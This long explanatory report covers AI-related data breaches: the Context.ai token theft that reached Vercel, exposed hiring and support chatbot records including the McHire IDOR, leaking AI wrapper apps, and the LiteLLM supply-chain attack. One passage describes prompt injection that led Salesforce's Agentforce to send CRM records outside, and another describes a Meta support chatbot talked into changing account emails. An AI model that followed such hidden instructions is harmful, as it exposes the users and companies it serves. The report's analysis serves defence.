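Some commentators, including Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, treated the connection as established. In Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025), he compared it to a Russian nesting doll, with the Salesloft breach exposing Gainsight and Gainsight exposing its customers. He may be right, but the only direct evidence that the Salesloft breach exposed Gainsight is the thieves' own claim, and they were trying to extort money and had reason to seem capable.

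Gainsight's customers also lost their connections for weeks. Zendesk, HubSpot and Gong, which sell support, marketing and sales software, cut their links with Gainsight as a precaution. Google disabled Gainsight's OAuth access, so customers who signed in to Gainsight through Google could not log in. Salesforce did not approve reconnection until December 10. In January, Gainsight told some customers to replace their keys for more than a dozen other services, including Mixpanel and Intercom, or lose those connections.

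To reconnect Gainsight, a customer's Salesforce administrator had to either install its new package or give the employee making the connection a special permission to approve apps that the company had not installed. Krempges attributes the permission requirement to a recent change by Salesforce. An ordinary employee therefore cannot connect such an app alone, whereas an employee at Vercel apparently could.

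### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Vercel hosts websites and apps for other companies. In June 2025, Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, which used AI agents to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. The agents could also act in a user's other apps, so Context.ai held OAuth tokens for those apps.

The two companies' bulletins, Vercel (2026) and Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), cover most of the attack, but its beginning comes only from outside researchers.

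| Step | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer, around February 2026 | Outside researchers only |
| An intruder enters Context.ai's Amazon cloud account, discovered in March | Context.ai |
| The intruder takes users' OAuth tokens | Context.ai, which considers it likely |
| A Vercel employee had given the Office Suite "Allow All" permissions | Context.ai |
| The attacker takes over that employee's Google Workspace account, then their Vercel account | Vercel |
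| The attacker reads some customers' environment variables | Vercel |

According to Forrester's *Game Over For Trust*, the Context.ai employee downloaded a cheat for the online game Roblox that came with Lumma Stealer, malware that copies passwords and login tokens from a computer. RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility* attributes a similar account to Vercel. The story is plausible, but neither Vercel's nor Context.ai's bulletin confirms it or mentions malware. Trend Micro at first dated the start of the intrusion to around June 2024, then revised its account to date it to the February infection.

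Context.ai says that in March it stopped the intruder, hired the security company CrowdStrike, warned one customer and shut down the servers behind the Office Suite. It realized only in April, when Vercel gave it new information, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Shutting down the servers would not have cancelled any stolen tokens, because Google decides whether to accept a token for Google Workspace. Neither company has said when the attacker used the Vercel employee's token, so it is unclear whether revoking all the tokens in March would have prevented that.

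It is also unclear how Context.ai protected the tokens. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai, and the OAuth Hoarding Problem* argues that either they were unencrypted or the intruder could reach the decryption key. That seems right, because an encrypted token would have been useless without the key. Arcade sells tools for connecting AI agents to other services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

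Neither company explains how a token led to control of the employee's whole Google account. If the token allowed the attacker to read email, they might have used password-reset messages to get the rest of the access, but that is a guess.

The attacker used the employee's Vercel account to get into Vercel's internal systems, then listed and decrypted customers' variables. Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19 and told affected customers to replace their credentials. It later searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional compromised accounts, along with some accounts whose signs of compromise appeared unrelated to this breach. Vercel has not published a total for either group.

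Vercel also publishes software packages, which could have spread the attack to many more companies. With help from GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, Vercel found no evidence that anyone had tampered with them. It declared the incident closed on October 16.

Someone using the ShinyHunters name offered data from the breach for sale, and RH-ISAC reported in its headline that the group had claimed responsibility. Borecraft (2026), a small website, describes the seller as an impersonator and reports that ShinyHunters disowned the listing, which later came down. Vercel does not attribute the attack to any group in its bulletin. Borecraft's account is weak evidence, but the listing doesn't establish who attacked Vercel, because a seller can easily use a well-known name to make stolen data look more valuable.

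### What one employee could agree to

Vercel had no contract with Context.ai. A Vercel employee needed only a work account to sign up for Context.ai's Office Suite and connect it to Vercel's Google Workspace.

Suppose Ruth signs up for an AI slide-making tool with her Dunmore account, and Google asks her whether the tool may read her email and open her files. Ruth decides, but she has access to hundreds of files that belong to Dunmore and its clients. If she agrees, the slide company gets a token that can open them. Nobody at Dunmore has asked how the slide company stores tokens or required it to report a theft. The slide company may not even know that Dunmore is at risk, because its records show only one user named Ruth.

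Context.ai was in a similar position. It had warned the one customer it knew was affected, but Vercel was not a customer. Vercel says the theft of the app's tokens potentially affected hundreds of users across many organizations, some of which may also not have known they had anything to check. Vercel published the app's identifier so Google Workspace administrators could search for it in their own accounts.

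An employee who wants an AI agent to gather figures from email and put them in a spreadsheet has to let it open both. Choosing "Allow All" also saves the employee from working out which permissions a future task might need. The employee may see this as a decision about their own work, but someone who steals the agent's access token may be able to use the employee's account to reach other people's data. At Vercel, that data included customers' passwords and keys.

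Google Workspace administrators can require their approval before employees connect an outside app. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant the broad permissions. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, but Vercel does not dispute this claim in its bulletin.

An approval rule would have sent the employee's request to an administrator. If the administrator had refused, Context.ai would have had no token for the employee's Vercel account, so the intruder could not have used one to enter Vercel's Workspace. Alternatively, the administrator might have limited the tool to files the employee chose. Neither decision would have prevented the malware infection or protected other companies whose employees used the tool.

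If Vercel had fully approved the tool, the same token would still have been in place. Vercel would have had a record of the connection, but that would have helped only if Vercel had heard about the March intrusion in time. An approval rule would also have done little to protect Drift's and Gainsight's customers, who had connected those products deliberately.

If approval takes weeks, however, an employee may copy company files into a private account and use the tool there, where an administrator cannot see or cancel the connection. A new approval rule also may not remove the apps that employees have already connected, so someone has to review those separately.

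### What marking a variable "sensitive" protected

Vercel encrypted even its customers' ordinary environment variables, but its systems could decrypt them. The encryption therefore did not stop an attacker inside those systems who could use them to read the variables, though it would have hindered a thief who had only a copy of the stored data.

Customers could instead mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026) reports that Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had accessed these variables, but the current version of Vercel's bulletin does not include that statement.

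The term "non-sensitive" was misleading because it described only how a customer had stored a value, which could still be secret. Suppose Owen hosts part of Fernhill's service on Vercel and adds three variables: the site's language, the gateway's API key and the database password. If he doesn't mark any as sensitive, Vercel counts all three as non-sensitive, and a thief who reads them can log in to Fernhill's database. Vercel told customers to treat any keys, tokens and passwords in such variables as potentially exposed. It has since introduced stronger default settings, so protection should depend less on customers remembering to ask for it.

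Marking the password as sensitive would not hide it from Fernhill's own program, or from a malicious package inside it.

Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project or an account would not make them safe. If Owen closed Fernhill's Vercel account without changing the database password, the thief could still use the stolen password.

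## Exposed records at hiring and customer-service chatbot vendors

Some vendors that run chatbots for employers and shops have left records open to anyone who guessed a simple password or found an unsecured storage folder. Reaching these records did not require stolen tokens, as it did for the Context.ai intruder. Security researchers discovered the exposure in most of the known cases, and it is often unclear whether a thief had found it first.

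### Why these vendors hold so much

Suppose Meg applies for a job at a burger restaurant. A chatbot asks for her phone number, her address, the shifts she can work and a photo of her passport. Her answers and the photo go to a vendor that runs the same chatbot for hundreds of employers, though Meg thinks she is giving them to the restaurant and may never see the vendor's name. If she doesn't get the job, the restaurant has little further use for her details, but the vendor may keep them for years.

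WotNot, an Indian company that lets businesses build their own chatbots, had 3,000 customers in 2024, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024). Such a vendor may not know what data it is storing, because its clients decide what their chatbots ask. Cluley (2024) reports in *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records* that a single WotNot storage folder also held resumes and travel itineraries.

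### Paradox.ai and the McDonald's applicants

Paradox.ai makes a hiring chatbot called Olivia. About 90 percent of McDonald's franchisees, the separate businesses that run most of its restaurants, use Olivia through a site called McHire. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry took a look at the site after reading complaints on Reddit that the bot was talking nonsense. They describe what they did in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*:

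1. They applied for a job at a local McDonald's, answered Olivia's questions and took a personality test. They also tried to manipulate the bot by typing instructions to it, but it seemed to be limited to prepared answers.
2. On the login page for restaurant owners, they noticed a small link for Paradox staff. They entered 123456 as both the username and the password, and found themselves administrators of a test restaurant whose employees all worked for Paradox.
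3. They applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and looked at the request their browser sent to fetch the application. It included a record number, roughly 64,185,742.
4. They lowered the number, and the server sent back the details of a real applicant.

The fault in step 4 is called an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. The server checked that the researchers had logged in, but not that they were entitled to the record they requested. The weak password alone would have exposed little more than a test restaurant. The IDOR was the bigger problem, and according to the researchers, anyone else with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited it.

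A record could include the applicant's name, email address, phone number, address and preferred shifts. It also came with a token that let the holder log in to the site as that applicant and read the raw chat messages.

The researchers wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. That figure appears to come from the record numbers, which count chats rather than people, and someone who applied to three restaurants may well have three records. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that most of the records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. Five of the seven records the researchers downloaded did contain personal information, but seven is too few to test the company's claim. The number of people exposed was therefore probably well below 64 million, though neither side has published a better count.

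Paradox also stressed that the researchers could reach chats, "NOT job applications". The distinction is weak because the product is designed to let people apply for jobs by chatting.

Paradox fixed the problem quickly once the report reached the right people. It had published no address for reporting security problems, so the researchers emailed employees more or less at random. They sent their report at 5:46 p.m. on June 30, and the password had stopped working by 7:31 p.m. Paradox confirmed the full fix the following evening, although it says it had finished within a few hours. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, McDonald's said it had ordered an immediate repair and that the effect was limited because the researchers had viewed only five applicants' records.

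Paradox was confident that nobody else had used the test account, since its records showed no logins between 2019 and when the researchers logged in. That doesn't rule out someone changing record numbers from an ordinary McHire account, and the company did not say in its statement whether it had searched for this. It admitted that it should have closed the test account years earlier and that its penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, had missed the flaw.

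A week later, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that in a separate incident at the end of June, malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from the personal device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam. Many of the passwords were slight variations on one another. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox accounts of several large clients, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Similar malware had infected another employee's computer in late 2024.

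Paradox confirmed the theft but said that few of the passwords still worked, and that it had required a central login with multifactor authentication since 2020. But the thief had also taken the developer's password for that central login, along with a cookie set to expire in December 2025. A stolen cookie can sometimes let a thief skip the second authentication step, although the login service may reject it before it expires. Krebs on Security did not report that anyone had used the stolen logins to open clients' records. Still, the theft makes it harder to accept Paradox's description of the McHire password as an isolated oversight. The company had passed two security audits in 2019, but said it did not hold its contractors to its own standards at the time.

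### Other exposed records

Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair company, uses an AI assistant called Samantha to book appointments by phone and online chat. Fowler (2026), in *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, describes finding three databases of its records with no password or encryption. They held chats, phone recordings and transcripts from 2024 to 2026, with customers' names, addresses and details of their appliances. When some customers failed to hang up properly, the system kept recording for up to four hours and picked up conversations unrelated to repairs.

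The exposure may not have been a vendor's mistake. Sears developed the underlying system itself, and Fowler could not tell whether Sears or a contractor ran the databases. He also could not tell how long they had been open or whether anyone else had found them.

CreditNirvana, an Indian company, is more clearly a vendor, because its AI agents call people about unpaid debts on behalf of lenders. Bureau of AI's *AI debt collection platform CreditNirvana exposed 6.6 million accounts* summarizes a WIRED report on two flaws that an independent researcher found at the company. The flaws exposed credit reports, ID cards, legal documents and call recordings from three large financial companies. Those lenders' borrowers had even less choice about the vendor than Meg had, because it contacted them.

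The hiring vendor Xobin left job applications, 18,629 resumes, and 3,129 copies of passports and other identity documents in an open storage folder, according to TechRadar's *AI-focused recruitment platform exposes half a million job seekers*. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found the folder on August 5 and warned the company immediately, but it stayed open until November 4. The same team had found an open folder belonging to the chatbot builder WotNot, and closing it took more than two months, according to TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online*.

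| Company | Exposed records | Who is known to have seen them | Time from warning to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradox.ai | About 64 million chat records, most without personal data according to Paradox | Two researchers, who downloaded seven | A few hours, according to Paradox |
| Sears Home Services | 3.7 million chats, recordings and other files | One researcher | By the next day |
| CreditNirvana | 6.6 million accounts and about 315,000 call recordings | One researcher | One day, according to the researcher |
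| Xobin | Applications from 523,074 people | Cybernews researchers | Three months |
| WotNot | 346,381 files | Cybernews researchers | More than two months |

The third column gives minimums, because there may be no record of who has viewed an open folder, and the CreditNirvana flaws may have existed for years before the researcher reported them.

The AI recruitment company Mercor has confirmed a breach that exposed client information in March 2026. teiss reports that Mercor stayed in contact with its business customers and gave each one the findings relevant to it. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security review. In several lawsuits, plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed personal data and that Mercor used interview recordings to train AI without properly telling people.

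It is less clear who, if anyone, told the people affected in the other cases. Paradox said it was in frequent contact with the affected client but did not mention contacting the five applicants. Sears' parent company told Fowler it had forwarded his warning to the person in charge of the chatbot, who never wrote back. CreditNirvana and its owner did not answer WIRED's questions. If Meg's details were in one of these collections, she would probably find out only from the news, and only if she knew which vendor the restaurant used.

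### Ordinary flaws and AI flaws

None of the five exposures in the table required anyone to trick an AI model. Carroll and Curry tried to trick Olivia and failed, then got in through a password problem that any website could have. WotNot and Xobin had made their storage folders publicly readable, and the Sears databases had no password. Fowler, in *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, calls the Sears case a "basic security failure", not a sophisticated attack. The published summary of the CreditNirvana flaws has less technical detail but contains no indication that the researcher manipulated a model.

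AI affected how much data could be exposed and what an intruder could have done with it. A company that answers calls with software can cheaply record and transcribe every one. At CreditNirvana, one of the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the AI agents and run their own calling campaigns. The attacker could thus have used an ordinary flaw to make fake debt collection calls from the lender's real system, with access to the debtor's credit report.

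Chattr, whose chatbot screened applicants for fast-food chains, had a similar weakness. 404 Media's *Hackers Break into AI Hiring Chatbot* reports that in early 2024, researchers created an account in Chattr's database service and could then read and change the data. They could see applicants' messages and some passwords, and they also seemed able to accept or reject applicants.

Some flaws are specific to AI. In 2025 the security company Noma found one in Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, which can read messages that strangers submit through a company's website. An outsider could hide instructions in such a message, and the agent might follow them and send CRM records to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce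 AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce fixed the problem by restricting the agent to trusted web addresses. The fix limits where a manipulated agent can send data but doesn't prevent the manipulation.

In May 2026, instructions spread on Telegram for getting Meta's support assistant to add a stranger's email address to an Instagram account and then reset the password. Intruders briefly defaced the Obama White House's account, among others, according to Krebs on Security (2026). This incident is harder to classify as an AI flaw. The attackers did persuade a chatbot, but Meta had let it change an account without reliably confirming who was asking, and an ordinary web form with the same gap would have been just as unsafe.

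The small number of known AI-specific cases may partly reflect how hard they are to detect. Researchers can find many open storage folders by scanning the internet automatically, but they have to test each AI agent separately, and a successful prompt injection may look like normal use in the company's logs.

### Keeping one client's records from another's

A vendor with many clients usually serves them from shared machines. Engineers call each client a tenant, and tenant separation means preventing one client from accessing another's records.

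Suppose Fernhill stores every accounting firm's conversations in one database and labels each one by firm. When Ruth asks for conversation 7310, Fernhill's server should check that she has logged in and that the conversation carries Dunmore's label. If a developer forgets the second check on even one type of request, Ruth can ask for 7309 and read a rival firm's work, which is the flaw McHire had. Long random conversation numbers would be hard to guess, but they can't replace the check because they leak, as they did when several chat sites sent theirs to trackers.

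Fernhill could instead give each firm its own database with its own password. A forgotten check would then expose only that firm's conversations. Maintaining hundreds of databases would cost Fernhill more, and small vendors with many small clients may decide against it.

Paradox says its other clients' systems were unaffected, so the separation between McDonald's and clients such as Pepsi apparently held. The separation between individual McDonald's restaurants failed. Paradox treated them as parts of one client, but many are separate businesses with no reason to see each other's applicants. WotNot's folder apparently had no useful separation between different companies' files. Electronics Media's *WotNot exposes 346K sensitive customer files* notes that the variety of documents suggested they came from many companies' customers, so one wrong setting exposed them all.

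The Paradox developer's reuse of one password was risky because separate databases offer limited protection if the same password opens them all. ServiceNow, which sells software for handling workplace requests, had a similar weakness. Each customer has its own copy of the system, but Aaron Costello of AppOmni told TechInformed that outside apps such as Slack proved their identity to the chatbot with a password that was the same in every copy. Anyone who learned the password could therefore approach any customer's chatbot. ServiceNow has since patched the flaw.

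Chatbots can also share the place where their code runs. *Rogue Agent* (July 2026), by the security company Varonis, describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building chatbots. An attacker could misuse the service's custom-code feature to plant a malicious program that stayed in place and copied conversations. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports that someone who took over one chatbot could in some cases interfere with others in the same Google Cloud project, a customer's own section of Google's cloud. The flaw did not let an attacker cross from one project to another. But if a web agency ran chatbots for a clinic and a bank in a single project, an attacker who took over the clinic's bot might also have reached the bank's.

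## Wrapper apps and model aggregators

Many people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through a third-party app, known as a wrapper, that keeps its own accounts and chat records. A wrapper that offers models from several companies is often called an aggregator. Like the hiring chatbots, these apps store large numbers of conversations, and some have left them just as exposed.

### Where the message goes

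Suppose Ruth wants help with a resignation letter and would rather not use the assistant that Dunmore pays for. She installs Larkspur, a fictional phone app that offers several well-known models for one monthly price, and chooses Claude.

1. The app sends her message to Larkspur's server.
2. The server saves the message under her account, so that she can find it again later or on another phone.
3. The server sends the message to Anthropic under Larkspur's own API key, along with the earlier messages in the conversation. The model doesn't remember those between requests, so Larkspur has to keep them somewhere.
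4. Anthropic sends back an answer. Larkspur's server saves that too and passes it to Ruth's phone.

Two companies have received the letter. Larkspur is Anthropic's customer, and the terms between them set what Anthropic may do with its copy and how long it may keep it. Those terms don't cover the copy in Larkspur's database, so Larkspur could store the letter for years even if Anthropic had agreed to keep nothing. Ruth can't delete the letter through Anthropic because she has no account there.

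She could easily overlook Larkspur's part in this. The app shows the name Claude above the conversation, and the answers read like those on Anthropic's site. If she has read Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, she may assume it applies.

### OmniGPT: a claimed theft

On January 27, 2025, the research group KrakenLabs warned that someone using the name Gloomer was selling data from the model aggregator OmniGPT for $100. According to the alert, which SecureWorld reproduces, the seller claimed to have 34 million chat messages, 30,000 email addresses and more than 6,000 links to files users uploaded. On February 12, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the hacker had released the conversations and contact details on a hacking forum.

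News reports overstated some of these numbers. SiliconANGLE and others wrote of 30,000 email addresses and phone numbers, but KrakenLabs said that only 20 percent of the addresses came with a phone number, or about 6,000. The count of 34 million messages may also be too high. If the 30,000 addresses covered all the users, each would have exchanged an average of more than 1,100 messages with the chatbots. SiliconANGLE described the 34 million as lines of conversation, and a single long answer can fill dozens of lines.

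The uploaded files reportedly included office projects, market reports and university assignments, and some contained passwords or billing details. SC Media's *OmniGPT claimed to be subjected to extensive breach* noted that the company had not responded to the claims. CPO Magazine said it was unclear how the hacker got in. The hacker posted samples, so some kind of theft is likely, but its reported size is based on the claims of the person selling the data.

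### Chat & Ask AI: any account could open every chat

The Turkish company Codeway claims more than 50 million users for its app Chat & Ask AI. In January 2026, a security researcher who goes by Harry found that he could read users' conversations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He downloaded a sample of about a million messages and 60,000 users. The records held each person's complete chat history, including some users' questions about how to kill themselves painlessly. They also showed the time of each chat, the model the user had chosen and the name they had given the chatbot.

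Codeway had made a mistake in its settings for Google's Firebase toolkit. Firebase can let an app on a phone read the database directly. The developer then has no server in between to check each request, so the database's own rules must decide who can see what. Google Cloud's *Fix insecure rules* describes three settings that matter here:

- Anyone on the internet can read and change the records.
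- Any signed-in user can read and change them.
- Only the user who owns a record can read or change it.

A new database starts closed to everyone, so developers have to loosen its access rules to get an app working. Some make the rules very permissive while testing and never tighten them again.

The second setting can still let strangers in because, as 404 Media explains, Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to become a signed-in user. Codeway's database apparently checked that Harry had signed in but not that the chats were his. McHire was missing the same check. The third setting adds it by comparing the user's ID with the owner's ID on the record.

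Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) instead suggests that Codeway used the first setting, which doesn't require signing in. 404 Media's version is probably more accurate, because its reporter saw emails about the flaw. The two settings were almost equally bad for Codeway's users, but a developer is less likely to notice the second. In *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, the researcher MrBruh tried both and found that Google's control panel showed a warning only for the first.

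Google told MrBruh that it emails developers every week about either setting, that developers choose these settings on purpose, and that some have good reasons to. It said it couldn't step in because doing so might break its customers' apps. That is a reasonable objection to closing databases automatically, but a warning in the control panel wouldn't break anything. Google said it was considering such a warning, but it closed the report without making a change.

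*Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that Harry told Codeway about the flaw on January 20 and that the company fixed it in all its apps within hours. The flaw had also exposed users of Codeway's other apps. Codeway did not answer questions from 404 Media or Fox News. Its website had promised "enterprise-grade security" and mentioned SSL, which encrypts messages on their way to a server but does not protect them in an open database. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* points out that the database may have been open for a long time before Harry found it, and that it is hard to tell whether anyone else copied it.

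The published totals don't agree. Harry also runs Firehound, a public list of apps that expose data. Its entry for Chat & Ask AI listed more than 406 million records from over 18 million users, according to 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data*. Volvoikar (2026), in *iOS Apps Have Been Leaking Users' Information. Here's How to Stop It*, reports that 380 million of those records were messages. Firehound therefore listed more messages than 404 Media did, but fewer people. 404 Media's count of people may include users of Codeway's other apps, but that wouldn't explain why its message count is lower.

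### How many AI apps leave their databases open

Harry then scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same kind of error in 103 of them, according to Malwarebytes. Neither Malwarebytes nor Hackread explains how he chose the 200, so we can't conclude that half of all AI apps have open databases. Firehound is even less useful for estimating a rate, because Harry set it up to list apps that expose user data. When 9to5Mac looked, 196 of the 198 apps on it did.

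Larger scans found much lower rates. Cybernews selected 38,630 apps that advertised AI features from a pool of 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for the addresses of databases and storage folders. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* reports that 285 Firebase databases had no access control.

MrBruh looked at 1.5 million popular Android apps of every kind and found usable Firebase settings in about 800,000. For each of these, a program tried to register a dummy account, then requested the number of entries under "users" in the app's database. If the program could not register, it made the request without signing in. If the database returned a count, a stranger could probably read the entries, so MrBruh never had to download anyone's data. This was much less invasive than taking 60,000 people's chats as a sample, but it meant MrBruh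 could not confirm what the databases contained. The program would also have missed any database that stored its users under another name.

A fourth team, at Wake Forest University, tested 444 iPhone apps with language model features. The servers for 92 of the apps accepted requests without checking who sent them, according to Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials*. The team mainly studied how outsiders could use an app's access to AI models, so these servers did not necessarily reveal anyone's chats.

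| Scan | Apps tested | Problem counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry | 200 iPhone apps | Firebase data open to outsiders | 103 apps (52%) |
| Cybernews | 38,630 Android apps advertising AI | Firebase databases with no access control | 285 databases (about 0.7% of the number of apps) |
| MrBruh | About 800,000 Android apps of all kinds with Firebase settings | User records open to a new account or to anyone | 11,126 databases (1.4%) |
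| Wake Forest University | 444 iPhone apps with language models | Servers that did not check who was asking | 92 apps (21%) |

Cybernews counted only databases that required no sign-in, so it would have missed those open to any signed-in user. That can't be the main reason its rate was so much lower than Harry's, because MrBruh tested for both errors and also got a low rate. The choice of apps probably matters more. Harry may have started with apps he already suspected, while many of the apps in MrBruh's scan used Firebase only for analytics and had no user records there to expose.

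Even a rate of 1 percent leaves thousands of open databases. Cybernews saw tables labeled as a proof of concept in 42 percent of the 285 databases, a sign that someone had already broken in and added them.

Codeway's quick repair was also unusual. MrBruh emailed the developers of nearly 10,000 apps, and a month later only 228 databases had been fixed. The Wake Forest team reported problems, mostly exposed keys and login tokens, to the developers of 282 apps. When it retested the apps after 90 days, 28 percent had been fixed and 23 percent were still open to the same misuse.

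### 302.ai: one folder for chats, videos and business customers

In October 2026, Cybernews reported finding an open storage folder belonging to 302.ai, an aggregator that offers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that more than 144,000 of the 17.6 million files were chat logs, each with the user's prompts, the answers, the model used and the cost, and that about 26,000 others were compressed archives of conversations and their attachments.

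Images, video and audio made up about 22 of the 22.7 terabytes exposed, so conversations were a small part of the data. Only some of the chat logs contained personal details, such as dates of birth and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. Cybernews did not publish the number of people affected, which is hard to estimate from the number of files because one person can generate hundreds of images.

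Some of those people had never used 302.ai directly. Several logs came from a customer support chatbot that a sex doll manufacturer ran on the service. The manufacturer's customers thought they were writing to the company, and few can have known that an aggregator was storing their messages.

302.ai's folder went offline after the researchers contacted the company. The researchers thought someone had probably left it open by accident. They found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the files, but as with WotNot's open folder, that doesn't rule out a download.

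| Service | Records exposed | Records known to have been downloaded | People affected | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGPT | 34 million messages or lines, according to the seller | All of them, if the seller's claim is true | About 30,000 email addresses | None when SC Media reported the claim |
| Chat & Ask AI | 300 million messages (404 Media) or 380 million (Firehound) | About 1 million messages, by Harry | Over 25 million (404 Media) or over 18 million (Firehound) | Fixed within hours; no public comment to 404 Media |
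| 302.ai | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | None known | No count | Folder taken offline |

### Companies further along the chain

An aggregator may send a user's message to a company other than the one that made the model. Anyone can run a model published for download, and an aggregator may choose among several inference providers that run it. The safety of the user's text then depends on the security of a provider whose name the user may never see.

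A test by the security company Dragos suggests that this risk is real. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the team planted decoys in two million prompts. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the team sent the prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026. The decoys included Amazon cloud keys and passwords that existed nowhere else, so any attempt to use one meant that the prompt had leaked. Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Dragos had marked some of the leaked prompts for zero data retention, an instruction not to store them.

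OpenRouter, an aggregator for developers, responded by dropping three providers and no longer offering 125 model connections as zero-retention options. It said that nobody had broken into its own systems and that it had told every customer who might be affected. Users of an ordinary wrapper app would still depend on the app to pass on such a warning.

### Why people use these apps, and what a careful one does

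SiliconANGLE notes that aggregators are popular because they let people try several companies' models without paying for a subscription to each. Someone who uses Claude for letters and Gemini for pictures can pay one bill and keep everything in one place. In countries where a model maker doesn't sell its product, an aggregator may be the only practical way to use it, though this can break the maker's rules and access may end suddenly.

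A wrapper can improve privacy in one respect. Larkspur sends Ruth's letter to Anthropic under the same key as thousands of other people's messages, so Anthropic can't easily tell that the letter is hers unless Larkspur adds her name or she writes it in the letter. But Larkspur can still link the letter to her, so her privacy improves only if Larkspur protects its records at least as well as Anthropic would.

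Larkspur's simplest precaution would be to keep chat histories on users' phones and delete its own copy after delivering each answer. An open database would then expose very little. But Ruth would lose her chats if she lost her phone, and many customers would probably object to that. Larkspur could instead save an encrypted backup that only a key on Ruth's phone can open. Its server would still have to read each message to pass it on, so an intruder there could copy new messages but not old ones.

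If Larkspur does keep readable chats, it should let only the owner of each chat open it. A developer can test this in a few minutes by creating two accounts and trying to open one account's chats from the other. Larkspur should also keep each business customer's records in separate storage, delete old chats on a schedule, and check for copies elsewhere. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes an unprotected Elasticsearch server at Vyro AI, whose apps include the chatbot Chatly. Companies often use Elasticsearch to search their logs, and a firm that secures its main database can easily forget about a server like that.

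Larkspur could also state above the conversation that it stores the messages, instead of showing only the name Claude. Without such a notice, Ruth can check by signing in on a second phone. If the resignation letter appears there, Larkspur has kept a copy, though it may have one even if the letter doesn't appear.

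## Gateways, software packages and stolen model access

Fernhill and Larkspur both pay for AI models through API keys, and gateways hold such keys for many providers. In March 2026, a criminal group planted malware in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program, to copy keys and passwords from the machines that installed it. The group apparently reached LiteLLM through a security tool that LiteLLM's developers ran to check their code.

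### Why a gateway holds so many keys

AI providers expect requests in slightly different formats, and any of them may stop working for an hour. If Fernhill's program dealt with each provider directly, Owen would have to write and maintain separate code for every one. With a gateway, he writes it once:

1. Fernhill's program sends the plumber's letter to the gateway in a standard format, with a key that works only at the gateway.
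2. The gateway checks that key and how much Fernhill has spent with it.
3. It picks a model, rewrites the request in the form the model's provider expects, and attaches Fernhill's key for that provider.
4. If the provider doesn't answer, the gateway tries another provider, using a different key.
5. It returns the answer and records the cost.

The gateway can switch providers in step 4 only if it already has a working key for the second provider, so Fernhill has to give it every provider's key in advance.

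A gateway can be safer than having none, because copies of the provider keys might otherwise end up in a dozen programs and on every developer's laptop. The developers need only gateway keys, which Owen can limit and cancel one at a time. But someone who breaks into the gateway can get all the provider keys at once. Prashant Kumar of the security company Forcepoint said that a single LiteLLM compromise gave attackers OpenAI, Anthropic and Azure credentials at the same time (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

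BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM, sells a cloud version, but many companies run the gateway on their own machines or build LiteLLM into their programs as a software package. BerriAI doesn't hold those companies' keys, so a thief couldn't get them from its database. The attackers instead put malicious code into the package for those companies to install.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security, checks software for known weaknesses. Developers often run it automatically in their build systems.

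On March 19, 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish an altered version of Trivy, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). They also replaced nearly every version of a component that developers use to run Trivy on GitHub. The altered component searched build systems for credentials and sent them to a web address that looked like Aqua Security's, much as the altered Codecov script sent out customers' secrets in 2021.

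The attackers belonged to TeamPCP, a cybercrime group that became known in late 2025. They used the stolen credentials to infect more software. By March 20, a self-spreading program was publishing infected versions of dozens of npm packages, and on March 23 the group altered tools from Checkmarx, another security company. Some of the developers who ran an infected tool published tools of their own, which the group could then infect using credentials stolen from those developers.

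LiteLLM used the Trivy scanner in its build system. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three mistakes that let the scanner do so much damage. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets that only other steps needed. Those secrets included a long-lived credential for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM had also not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so its build system could pick up a new one that nobody at the company had checked.

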